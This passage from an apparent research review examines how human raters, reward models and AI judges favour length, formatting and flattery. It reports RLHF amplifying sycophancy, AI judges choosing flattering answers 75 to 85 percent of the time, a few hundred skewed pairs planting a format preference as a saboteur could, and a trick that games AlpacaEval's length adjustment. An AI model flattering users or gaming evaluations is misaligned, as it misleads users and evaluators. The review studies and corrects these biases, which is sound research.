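Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, separated length from accuracy more cleanly. They had a model answer a question and then, in a separate step, explain the answer it had chosen. For 179 of their 301 participants, they varied the explanation's length and how confident it sounded, with three levels of each. The participants estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The questions were difficult, and the models answered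 only 50 to 63 percent correctly.

Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, even though the extra length did not make the answer more accurate. Length was no evidence that an answer was right in this study, because the researchers could request a long explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

This study is weaker evidence about style alone, because a longer explanation usually contains more reasons. Readers who knew little about the subject may have been responding to those reasons, even if they were wrong, rather than to length. Isolating length would require explanations that grew longer without adding any apparent reasons. People in the study also judged one answer at a time, whereas Arena's voters compare two.

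*Judging the Judges* (2026) includes a small test in which two people compared formatted and plain versions of the same answers. They chose the formatted version in 57 percent of their 60 verdicts. One chose it 63 percent of the time, and the other was evenly split. The margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the result could reflect anything from a slight dislike of formatting to a clear preference for it. Most of the AI judges in the study chose the formatted version almost every time.

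### Experts and lay raters

If style matters mainly to people who cannot check the content, experts should respond to it less. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from a project in which 102 researchers judged AI answers to scientific questions. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival was 1.2 percentage points less likely to win, a difference that was not statistically significant. On Arena, an answer that much longer was about 6 points more likely to win. Several AI judges comparing the same scientific answers favoured longer ones.

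The researchers were 4.2 points more likely to choose an answer that contained material its rival lacked. Unlike the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure*, they were 3.5 points less likely to choose the answer with more citations. The researchers could open the cited sources, so they had less need to rely on the number of citations.

The two groups may have treated length differently for reasons other than expertise. Hou and colleagues controlled for the amount of unique material when they measured the effect of length, and Arena's formula does not. If people like long answers because they contain more, this adjustment would remove most of the preference for length in any group of raters. Scientific questions may also need answers of a different length from everyday ones. A fair comparison would have experts and lay people judge the same answers and would analyse their votes the same way.

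*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares crowdworkers and experts on the same texts, though it concerns emotional support rather than length or formatting. In one set of conversations, crowdworkers found strong signs that the supporter had understood the other person's feelings in 50 percent of cases, while experts found them in only 20 percent. Both groups noticed when a reply mentioned the person's feelings, but the experts sometimes rated it as a weak attempt where a crowdworker rated it as a strong one. This fits the idea that lay raters give more credit for the form of a good answer, but there is no objectively correct rating of empathy, so the experts' ratings are also a matter of judgment. Presentation can also influence experts, since the economists who refereed papers rated the research itself more highly when the papers had been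 edited.

### Whether a preference for style is a fluency effect

Two thousand tokens are roughly 1,500 English words, which take about six minutes to read. Scale found that the longer answer usually wins, the opposite of what we would expect if voters judged answers by the total effort of reading them. The preference for slow answers is also hard to explain by ease, because waiting is tedious.

A preference for long answers could still be a fluency effect, because ease may depend on each sentence rather than on the whole text. A long answer that explains every step can be easier to follow than a dense short one. Voters may also skim, in which case a long answer with clear headings takes little effort to read. Both points are reasonable, but together they let fluency explain a preference for either long or short answers, unless someone measures how easy the answers felt.

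A simpler explanation is that voters take length as a sign of effort or thoroughness. This would also explain why they favour slow answers, and it would match how employers on Freelancer.com treated tailored cover letters. A voter could find a long answer tiring and still choose it because it looks thorough.

The French data include measures that are closer to ease of reading than answer length is, but neither a French readability score nor average sentence length was reliably associated with votes. In an earlier version of the data, Zilinskas and colleagues also tried a measure related to perplexity, or how unexpected a text is to a language model, and it added nothing beyond length and readability. Varied vocabulary was one of the best predictors of winning, even though a text that keeps introducing new words is, if anything, harder to read. Similarly, Hosking and colleagues found that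 people gave somewhat higher quality ratings to answers with more complex language.

These results are evidence against a strong fluency effect, but they do not rule one out. Readability formulas do not measure whether an argument is easy to follow. Most current models also write smoothly, so two answers may rarely differ enough in ease of reading to affect votes.

Bold text is a better candidate than length because it makes the main points easier to find without adding claims. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies of learning materials, in which headings, emphasis and similar signals reduced the mental effort learners reported. But the signals also helped people remember the material and apply it to new problems. If bold text does the same in an AI answer, voters who prefer it are choosing a more useful answer, and the ease they feel comes from understanding it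 better.

Bold text was associated with 15.8 percent higher odds of winning when people voted after one prompt, but only 3.1 percent higher odds when they voted after several. The association between varied vocabulary and winning hardly changed. Voters may rely less on visible signals once they know more about how a model behaves. But people chose whether to continue a conversation, and those who continued may have had different questions or more patience. A randomised trial could test the first explanation by adding bold text to some answers in short and long conversations.

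### Measuring felt ease

Some studies of AI writing ask readers about qualities close to felt ease. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) matched human and AI articles for length and asked readers about clarity, completeness and persuasiveness. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers compared scientific texts with versions that a language model had polished. They tended to prefer the polished versions, most strongly for clarity and excitement. However, ratings of clarity are only a rough substitute for ratings of felt ease, because a reader can recognise that a text is clear and still find it tiring.

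One group should rate how easy the answers are to read while another votes on them, as in Souza and Markman's experiment with accented reviews. If the same people do both, one judgment may affect the other. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some answers that belonged to a different question, the crowdworkers rightly marked them as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, although the mismatch had not changed any facts. Similarly, someone who likes an answer may say that it was easy to read. Reading time per word would provide a check that doesn't depend on opinion.

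The experimenters would also have to create the style differences themselves. They could take one answer and make one version without bold text and headings, one padded with repetition, and one in pale grey type. A short quiz would show who had understood the answer. Grey type makes the answer harder to read without removing anything that helps explain it, so if that version loses votes among people who understood the answer fully, ease of reading itself probably matters. If removing the bold text and headings loses votes only when it also lowers quiz scores, voters were rewarding formatting that helped them understand. If the padded version wins although readers find it more tiring and learn nothing more from it, the preference for length is a bias, but not a fluency effect.

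A large voting site could easily do this. Detecting a preference of 56 to 44 with 80 percent power takes about 500 independent votes. Detecting a preference of 52.6 to 47.4, the size of the French association with bold text, takes about 2,900. Compar:IA's July 2026 release alone contains more than 40 times that many votes.

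## How reward models and AI judges learn and amplify style preferences

Developers also use votes on AI answers to train reward models, which then shape how later models write. If a style wins answers slightly more votes than their content deserves, this process can make the style far more common than the votes alone would suggest.

### How a slight lean grows

Suppose raters compare equally good answers and choose the one with bold text 55 percent of the time. A reward model that fits these votes with the Bradley–Terry formula gives bold text a bonus of about 0.2, the natural logarithm of 55/45. When developers train a model to earn high scores, they usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from how it wrote before. Among answers that are otherwise equal, the best trade-off between score and penalty changes the odds of using a style to

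new odds = old odds × e^(b/β)

Here b is the style's bonus and β is the strength of the penalty. If the model used bold text in 10 percent of its answers before and β is 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4-fold and bold text appears in 45 percent of answers. If β is 0.05, it appears in 86 percent. This further increase comes from the weaker penalty, since the raters' preference is the same in both cases. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, so the figures illustrate the mechanism rather than predict what a developer will see.

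*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes a similar argument about a model's habit of agreeing with the user. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of training just described.) Optimisation can amplify a bias but not create one, so the bias must come from the learned reward. If raters favour answers that affirm what the user said, those answers will also earn a higher learned reward. The paper also shows that under strong optimisation the outcome depends heavily on the few highest-scoring answers, and odd scores among them can reverse the direction of the change in the model's behaviour.

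Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe earlier work by Gao and colleagues, who found that training a model hard against an imperfect reward model can make its real performance worse. They also mention image classifiers that linked certain activities with men or women more often than their training pictures did. Amplification can therefore begin when a model learns from the data, before anyone uses its output to train another model.

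### Format preferences in people, GPT-4 and reward models

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) looked for style preferences in existing preference data. In about 50,000 human votes from Arena, 7.6 percent of winning answers contained bold text, compared with 4.5 percent of losing ones. For lists, the figures were 38.8 and 31.7 percent. In data where GPT-4 picked the winners, 42.8 percent of winning answers contained bold text, compared with 16.8 percent of losing ones. Both people and GPT-4 favoured longer answers, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, and GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links. These figures allow only a rough comparison, because GPT-4 and the Arena voters judged different answers, and the formatted ones may have been better.

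To isolate the effect of each formatting feature, Zhang and colleagues took answers that contained it and made copies without it. They produced 200 pairs for each feature and had GPT-4 and several smaller models judge them. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the version with the feature won, counting a tie as half a win.

| Judge or reward model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
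| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 75.0 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 64.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| Zephyr | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 58.0 |

The models do not all favor decoration in general. FsfairX nearly always gave answers with emojis lower scores, and its preferences largely match those in its training data.

These percentages measure how consistently a model favours a feature, not how strongly. The two versions have the same words, so even a tiny bonus decides the outcome. A reward model that had learned exactly the 55 percent preference in the earlier example would choose the bold version in every pair. A score of 98 percent is therefore not evidence that the model's preference is stronger than people's. The size of the bonus matters when the answers differ in quality, and Zhang and colleagues found cases where bold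 text led GPT-4 to choose the answer with worse content. No people judged the matched pairs, so the test cannot show how far the models' preferences differ from people's.

### How little skewed data is enough

Zhang and colleagues then tested how easily a reward model picks up a format preference. They started with 71,600 pairs of answers that differed clearly in quality and deleted the pairs that contained the format being tested. Then they added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had bold text or a list and the rejected answer was the same text without that formatting.

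The reward model trained without the added pairs chose the version with a list 51 percent of the time. This rose to 71.5 percent when the added pairs made up 0.14 percent of the data, and to 77.5 percent when they made up 0.7 percent, which is at most about 500 pairs. Bold text needed slightly more added pairs to show a clear effect. The model chose the version with bold text 57.5 percent of the time without added pairs and 61 percent with the smallest addition, a difference that could be due to chance. With the 0.7 percent addition, it did so 88 percent of the time.

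So few pairs were enough partly because the answers in each added pair differed only in format, and no other pair in the data contradicted them. In ordinary votes, some formatted answers lose and others win because they are better, so the same share of biased votes would probably have less effect. The experiment is a better guide to what a saboteur or a small group of raters with a firm habit could do than to the effect of ordinary votes.

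Zhang and colleagues then used these reward models to train a language model, Llama 3 8B, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better of two answers more likely and the worse one less likely. The language model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. After training, the language model used more bold text and lists whichever reward model had picked the answers, even the one trained without added pairs, which had almost no preference for lists. Zhang and colleagues conclude that deleting formatted examples doesn't solve the problem. Another possible explanation for the increase is that the answers with lists were often more complete, in which case a fair judge would have picked them too.

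Training in rounds increased the use of formatting further. One language model learned from 60,000 prompts at once. Another learned from 20,000 at a time and wrote new answers before each round. After one round, it already used about as much formatting as the model trained on all 60,000, and later rounds added more, probably because the reward model had more lists to choose from once the language model began using them more. PPO, which scores the model's new answers throughout training, also led to more formatting than the single pass. These were small models, and Zhang and colleagues lacked the computing power to repeat the online experiments on larger ones.

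### Where models depart from human taste

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) also had people judge matched pairs of answers, which differed in one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to add more of it, then rewrote those versions to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites because a difference between a rewrite and the original might have come from the rewriting itself.

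Three people judged each pair of answers, and the majority's choice counted as the human verdict. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared these verdicts with those of four reward models and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They calculated how often a model chose the altered answer and how often it disagreed with the majority. On average the models disagreed with the majority 39.4 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for random choice. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed more often than random choice would.

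Models sometimes strongly preferred a feature that people also liked. They chose the version with a list 89.5 percent of the time, and people liked lists about as much as the reward models did, so the two disagreed on only about 15 percent of those pairs. The AI judges chose the flattering answer roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about half the time and the reward models slightly less often than people.

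Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the preference data that all the reward models had learned from. Annotators had chosen the structured answer in 65.5 percent of pairs where only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon in 54.4 percent of pairs where only one contained it. The slight preference for jargon may have been due to something that often accompanies it, such as expertise. People liked jargon less when the experiment isolated it, but the reward models had apparently learned to favor the jargon itself.

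The rewrites did not isolate each feature perfectly. For a sample question about the benefits of exercise, the longer answer adds jogging, a daily 30 minutes and the stress hormone cortisol, so it has more detail and jargon as well as more words. The flattering answer praises the question and hardly mentions any benefit, so people may have rejected it more for its lack of information than for its flattery. Majority votes from three people are also noisy, so even a model that matched average human taste would differ from those votes on some pairs.

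### Corrections during training

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by training them on counterexamples. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the answer that people had rejected. The other answer was still labeled as preferred, so the training data repeatedly showed the answer with the added feature losing. The table shows the change in the share of pairs on which the reward models disagreed with people.

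| Feature | Change in disagreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| List structure | +4.7 |

The training reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. The models did about as well as before on RewardBench, a set of pairs in which researchers already know the better answer. Disagreement rose for two features, lists and flattery. The models' preference for lists had already matched people's, and their preference for flattery had been weaker, so training them to penalise both moved them further from human preferences.

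Zhang and colleagues built their correction into the reward model, which they trained to produce two scores whose sum predicted people's choices. Training penalized correlation between the first score and the amount of bold text or the number of lists, and rewarded that correlation in the second. The second score therefore captures the effect of format, and the first is meant to reflect quality alone.

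Bold text appeared in fewer than 2 percent of the answers, so many batches of training data contained none and the penalty was unstable. At first the correction removed the format preference but made the reward model much worse at judging quality. Zhang and colleagues solved this by grouping the pairs that contained the format and applying the penalty only to them. Before the correction, the reward model scored the bold version higher in 89 percent of matched pairs and the version with a list higher in 92.5 percent. Afterwards, these rates were 50.5 and 53 percent, and accuracy on RewardBench fell by at most about one point in any category. Deleting every pair with bold text or lists also removed the preference, but discarded 57 percent of the data and lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points.

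A target of 50 percent assumes that format has no value. If a list makes instructions easier to follow, a reward model that gives lists no credit leaves out something useful. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* argues that developers who want models to match people should correct only the difference between model and human preferences. Removing a preference that people share can widen that difference, as happened with lists in the counterexample experiment. But matching people would also preserve their mistakes, such as overlooking errors in confident answers, so the right target depends on whether the human preference is justified.

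*BA-DPO* (2026) describes a version of DPO designed to correct for biases that annotators share. One test adds a known amount of bias to the data, and another uses 30,847 real judgments from 227 identified annotators. The researchers adjust for answer length when measuring formatting, because a model could otherwise seem to have stopped formatting excessively when it had only started writing shorter answers.

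### Adjusting AI judges for length

Developers also use AI judges to compare finished models, and a preference for length can distort those results too. In AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark in 2024, GPT-4 Turbo compared a model's answers to 805 instructions with baseline answers, also written by GPT-4 Turbo, and the model's score was its win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that a developer could easily manipulate this score. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9 percent when they told it to be concise and 64.3 percent when they asked for as much detail as possible.

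Their solution resembles Arena's style control. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(model term + φ × tanh(d/s) + instruction term)

The model term measures how much better the model is than the baseline overall, and the instruction term accounts for how hard each instruction is. The length difference is d, s is its standard deviation, and φ is how much length counts for that model. Because tanh levels off, 100 extra words matter less when an answer is already far longer than the baseline's. To get the adjusted win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions over all the instructions. The baseline's win rate then ranged only from 41.9 percent when its answers were concise to 51.6 percent when they were detailed.

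This formula created a new way to cheat, because a developer could cut a model's bad answers down to a few characters and the regression would attribute their losses to length. With this trick, some GPT-4 answers that won 3.7 percent of comparisons on the ordinary measure received an adjusted win rate of 25.9 percent. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty that keeps φ small, but it lowered the adjusted rate only to 12.2 percent.

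After the adjustment for length, the ranking of 38 models agreed better with Arena's. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Arena's voters also favour long answers, so if they and GPT-4 had valued length equally, removing the effect of length from one ranking should have made the two less alike. One possible explanation is that developers tuned their models to suit AlpacaEval. The models that lost most from the adjustment were open ones that had gone through RLHF, which is consistent with this.

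*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* reports the opposite pattern. In 5,000 comparisons from Arena, all six AI judges favoured shorter answers and bold text more than people did. GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's own judge, showed the same preference for brevity. The study compared verdicts on individual answers, which is more direct than comparing rankings of whole models. It also estimated the effect of length with other features held fixed, so a judge could still favour long answers overall if they contain more bold text. The data are observational, and the smaller sample of technical questions showed no significant differences between judges and people.

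### When length carries information

Long answers often contain more information, so a judge that favours them may be responding to the content. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) divide an answer's quality into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information it contains. In one test, they tripled the length of GPT-4's answer by repeating it, and the longer version won fewer than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers padded with unrelated detail also lost, while more informative ones won.

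Hu and colleagues therefore compared answers of similar length instead of subtracting the effect of length afterwards. In their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 writes five reference answers to each instruction, the shortest under 200 words and the longest between 800 and 1,000. The AI judge compares a model's answer with the reference answer in the same length range. The table gives GPT-4's win rates under three sets of instructions, according to people and the AI judge.

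| Instructions to GPT-4 | People, usual reference | AI judge, unadjusted | AI judge, length-controlled | People, similar length | AI judge, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The length-controlled figures estimate what the judge would choose if the answers were equally long. Hu and colleagues point out that these figures are far from people's verdicts on the usual reference, by 24 points for the concise answers, but the answers in that comparison differed in length. Comparing the figures with people's verdicts on answers of similar length is fairer, and gives gaps of about 6, 2 and 10 points. These are still larger than AdapAlpaca's gaps of about one point. The largest is for the answers that were both longer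 and better, where the regression seems to have removed credit for quality along with credit for length.

When AdapAlpaca requires an 800-word reference answer to a simple question, GPT-4 may have to pad it, which makes it easy to beat. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an answer to a given length can change its quality.

They also used the benchmark to measure how much of the benefit of DPO comes from length, and found that most of the benefit remained when they compared answers with references of similar length. For the largest model they tested, training with DPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval by 8.3 points, while the average answer grew from 184 to 267 words. Against references of similar length, the gain was 7.0 points. For the smallest model, the gain fell from 4.7 points to 3.2.

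### Grading against explicit criteria

A judge asked only which answer is better must decide which qualities matter, so style can influence its choice. Developers can instead give it specific requirements. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format preferences in a dataset for which GPT-4 had scored helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately. ArmoRM, which also scores several qualities, had almost no preference about lists and emojis, but it chose the version with bold text in 98 percent of pairs. Scoring qualities separately therefore does not reliably remove a format preference.

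Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether explicit criteria prevent another bias, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Twelve models graded one another's work one yes-or-no criterion at a time. For programming problems, each criterion was a test that the program either passed or failed, so the researchers knew the right verdict. They measured self-preference as

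ratio = share of its own failures a judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Most judges had ratios above 1 on the programming problems. GPT-5's ratio was 20, because it wrongly passed 38 percent of the tests that its own programs had failed but only 1.9 percent of those that unrelated models' programs had failed.

GPT-5 writes better programs than most of the others, so its mistakes may be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared programs that the twelve judges had found about equally difficult to grade. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups, but it was zero in the easiest. These results do not show that GPT-5 favors its own style, because a model that misinterprets a problem when writing a program may misinterpret it the same way when grading, and so pass its own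 error regardless of how the code looks.

When the largest models from five families judged by vote, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20 to about 4. It stayed above 1, perhaps because the judges sometimes make the same mistakes. Self-preference was much weaker on a second benchmark, which tests whether answers follow simple instructions, and letting judges reason longer did not reduce it. On that benchmark, grading by criteria produced less self-preference than picking the better of two answers, but no less than giving a single overall score.

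On a benchmark of medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of more than 4 points out of 100, enough to change the ranking of closely matched models. Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy. Because the criteria were subjective, the researchers had no objectively correct verdicts and used the majority verdict of five AI judges as their standard.

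### Whether machines have a counterpart to fluency

The nearest thing in a language model to ease of reading is perplexity. The model assigns a probability to each token in a text, given everything before it, and

perplexity = e^(−average log probability per token)

If the model gave every token in a text a probability of one in ten, the text's perplexity would be 10. Text that the model predicts well has low perplexity, and the model's own writing usually falls in this group.

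*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) proposes that AI judges favour their own answers because they prefer predictable text, whoever wrote it. All but two of the judges in the study gave higher ratings to answers with lower perplexity, meaning text that was more predictable to the judge. This pattern did not seem to depend on whether the judge had written one of the answers. The preference resembles the human tendency to believe statements that are easy to process.

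Pombal and colleagues tested whether predictability fully explains self-preference in nine judges by comparing answers with similar perplexity. If it did, the self-preference ratio should fall to 1. Among the most predictable quarter of answers, the ratio was 1.48 for programming problems, 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for simple instructions. Only the first two were reliably above 1, and the medical figure only barely. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own answers to be informative. Even within the most predictable quarter, a judge's own answers may still be the most predictable ones, which could account for a ratio as small as 1.03. The programming result is harder to explain that way, but it may reflect repeated misunderstandings rather than taste.

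Judges showed more self-preference on answers they recognised as their own. For the programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 when a judge correctly identified its own work and 0.72 when it did not. Perplexity could still explain the preference, because a model might recognise its writing by how predictable it is.

Other evidence also suggests that predictability only partly explains judges' preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between an answer's relative perplexity and a judge's preference for it, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9 to 16 percent of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, one judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. A judge can thus favour a language for reasons other than predictability. A judge may also rate its own answers highly because they are good,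 so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts independent quality ratings before measuring self-preference.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) follows models through the stages of training. Post-training made their writing more predictable but hardly changed how much they favoured predictable writing when they acted as judges. If the models simply preferred text resembling their own output, their preference for predictable writing should have changed too.

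Even a strong link between perplexity and ratings would be only an analogy to human fluency. A person slows down at a difficult sentence and may notice the effort, whereas a standard language model does the same amount of computation for a surprising word as for an expected one, so low perplexity does not mean less computation. None of these studies shows that an AI judge has a feeling of ease and mistakes its source. In people, the best evidence for such misattribution is that the fluency effect can shrink when they learn where the ease came from, or reverse when they have learned to associate ease with falsehood. The perplexity studies do not test for anything similar. A judge might also favour predictable answers for a good reason, since a correct answer to a common question often resembles many texts in the model's training data.

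Some text, such as a standard legal disclaimer, is easy for a model to predict but tiresome for a person to read.

The ease with which people read a text may still affect how models behave. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* describes earlier research that attributes the narrow range of AI writing partly to human preference data, because raters favour familiar text. If raters favour it because it feels easy to read, a reward model could learn that preference from their votes and pass it on to the models it is used to train, without any of these models finding the text easy.

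## Corrections for listeners, reviewers and raters

Developers can repair a reward model by changing its training data. To correct people's judgments, researchers have tried changing the instructions people receive, the material they judge and how they judge it.

### Judging truth at first reading

An easy correction is to ask people, when they first see a statement, whether it is true. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh tested this in four experiments in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*. In one of them, 68 students read statements and rated either how interesting or how true each one was. They then rated the truth of old and new statements from 1 to 6, and then took a quiz that showed which facts each student knew. The table gives the average final ratings of the false statements.

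| First task | Did the student know the fact? | New falsehoods | Repeated falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating interest | Yes | 2.66 | 2.95 |
| Rating interest | No | 3.93 | 4.07 |
| Rating truth | Yes | 2.44 | 2.32 |
| Rating truth | No | 3.87 | 4.02 |

Rating truth first removed the effect of repetition only when students knew the fact, and this held in another experiment with a two-day delay. Brashier and colleagues conclude that asking people to rate truth prompts them to use their knowledge. This adds little time. In their first experiment, people took 5.6 seconds to rate a statement's truth and 4.1 seconds to rate its interest. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* (Calvillo and Smelter, 2020) reports a similar benefit for news headlines.

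Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found that people may not need knowledge of a subject to avoid rating repeated claims as truer. They showed people claims about invented products, labelled as advertising, as the result of a scientific study, or not at all. The 527 people who only read the claims later rated repeated ones as truer than new ones. In a second experiment, 519 people rated the claims' truth at first reading, and repetition then made no reliable difference to their later ratings.

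Nobody could have known anything about these brands. Bell and colleagues suggest that people sometimes remember their earlier judgment and rely on it instead of on ease of processing. The labels may also have given participants something to judge by, which Brashier's students lacked when they did not know a fact. The comparison is somewhat weak because reading and rating took place in separate experiments.

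The protection also seems temporary. Ye and colleagues report that it disappears after about two days, and Bell and colleagues cite an experiment in which the effect of repetition was back after a week. The instruction comes too late for a slogan that someone has already heard many times.

### Warnings and the size of a correction

In *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) tested whether the timing of a warning matters. In one experiment, 282 people read trivia claims and, 20 minutes later, judged them along with new ones. Some learned before the first reading that half the claims were false, while others learned this only before judging them.

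| Warning | New claims accepted | Repeated claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 78% |
| Before judging only | 46% | 80% |
| Before reading and before judging | 53% | 65% |

Across three experiments by Jalbert and colleagues, an early warning cut the effect of repetition on judged truth from 1.42 to 0.68 standard deviations, while a late one made no difference. Ye and colleagues found no reliable benefit from warnings across the literature, and suggest that a warning adds little in studies that already ask people to judge truth at first reading. Jalbert and colleagues randomly assigned warnings to people who read the claims without judging their truth at first, so their result is a better guide to ordinary reading.

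Warnings can also reduce accent bias. Accent Bias in Britain's *Reducing bias through training* describes an experiment in which 480 members of the British public rated three candidates for a job at a law firm. One spoke Received Pronunciation, the traditional prestige accent of England, and the others had London or south-eastern accents that earlier listeners had rated as less employable. Telling raters about accent bias narrowed the gaps between the candidates' ratings more consistently than four other strategies. However, the account gives no effect sizes, and the raters may only have wanted to look fair.

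Knowing about a bias doesn't tell a person how much to correct. Suppose a bad line takes *b* points off a listener's rating of the physicist, and the listener adds *c* points back:

error after correcting = |b − c|

The correction helps only if *c*, the number of points added, is less than twice *b*, the number lost. If the line lowered the physicist's rating by 1 point, adding half a point halves the error, but adding 3 points leaves her rating 2 points too high. The listener cannot observe *b* because she has not heard the clean version. Published averages are a poor substitute, since the penalty for a tinny microphone was more than twice as large in the original hiring experiment as in the replication. For trivia spoken in a foreign accent, the best estimate of the penalty is close to zero, so a listener who makes a large allowance for an accent will probably believe the speaker too much.

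### Transcripts and converted accents

A transcript removes the effects of microphone quality and accent, so the reader doesn't have to correct for either. It also hides clues to the speaker's background. The World Economic Forum's *It's time we talked about social status bias in job interviews* (2019) describes research in which pronunciation revealed people's social status more accurately than what they said.

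Someone has to make and check a transcript, and its readers lose the speaker's emphasis and tone, which can show how sure the speaker is. Unrehearsed speech also looks clumsy in print, so a transcript can replace one source of disfluency with another. Nonnative grammar remains visible.

Accent-conversion software changes a speaker's accent but keeps the words. Taveras, Tonguc and colleagues (2025), in *Foreign Accents and Employer Beliefs*, come close to testing its effect. They recorded workers reading a short text about their favourite drinks, desserts and colours. From each recording they made two clips in the same artificial voice, one with the worker's accent and one with a neutral American accent. Participants acting as employers heard one kind of clip and estimated how many of 15 test questions each worker had answered correctly.

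When employers could hear the accents, they rated accented workers 0.33 questions lower than native speakers in mathematics and 0.66 lower in verbal skills. These gaps did not match the workers' real scores. Employers also offered accented workers 3.0 cents (about 4 percent) less for mathematics and 7.2 cents (about 8 percent) less for verbal skills.

The study suggests that hiding an accent can change how able a speaker seems. It cannot show whether this is because the speech is easier to understand or because the speaker no longer sounds foreign, since a neutral accent changes both. It also did not test whether people are more likely to believe a claim when they hear it in a converted voice. The neutral clips came from written transcripts, so they were probably cleaner than live conversion would be.

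One objection to accent conversion is that it makes the speaker responsible for the listener's bias. Accent Bias in Britain argues that nobody should have to reject their own social group. Conversion does not change listeners' beliefs, and if it became common, people who kept their accents might stand out more. An organiser can avoid singling anyone out by giving the audience transcripts for every speaker. *Unfair accent bias making hiring harsh on women*, a policy brief from the Australian National University, recommends accent-blind hiring, in which the employer likewise changes the procedure.

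### Editing and rewriting text

Editing every paper before review would be the written equivalent. Feld and colleagues did not test this, because each of their economists saw a mixture of edited and original papers. Editing seemed to help badly written papers more, so editing all of them should narrow the differences in writing quality. But at six hours per paper, a conference with 200 submissions would need 1,200 hours of editing. Authors would also have to answer the editors' questions and check that the edits hadn't changed their meaning.

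A language model can rewrite a text in seconds, so raters could compare two AI answers in the same style, whereas style control only adjusts for style after they vote. But rewriting often changes the content.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Between 37.5 and 64 percent of the scientific paraphrases expressed more or less certainty than the original, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. In one example, a radiologist had listed a lung disease as a possible explanation, and the paraphrase presented it as the explanation. Better instructions reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

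These percentages include slight shifts. An AI judge detected the shifts, though it agreed with the average human view better than a typical person did. Several of the models were small, so stronger ones may do better. Readers overlook mistakes in assertive answers, so a rewriter that turns "may" into "is" replaces one style bias with another.

Another model checking the rewrite can miss a change in meaning. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) changed one expression in each of 80 passages, for example from "often" to "always". He then had a model reword everything except the altered sentence, and asked four models whether the result kept the original meaning. The correct answer was always no, and the table shows how often each model wrongly said yes.

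| Checking model | Only the expression changed | Rest reworded too | Reworded, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |

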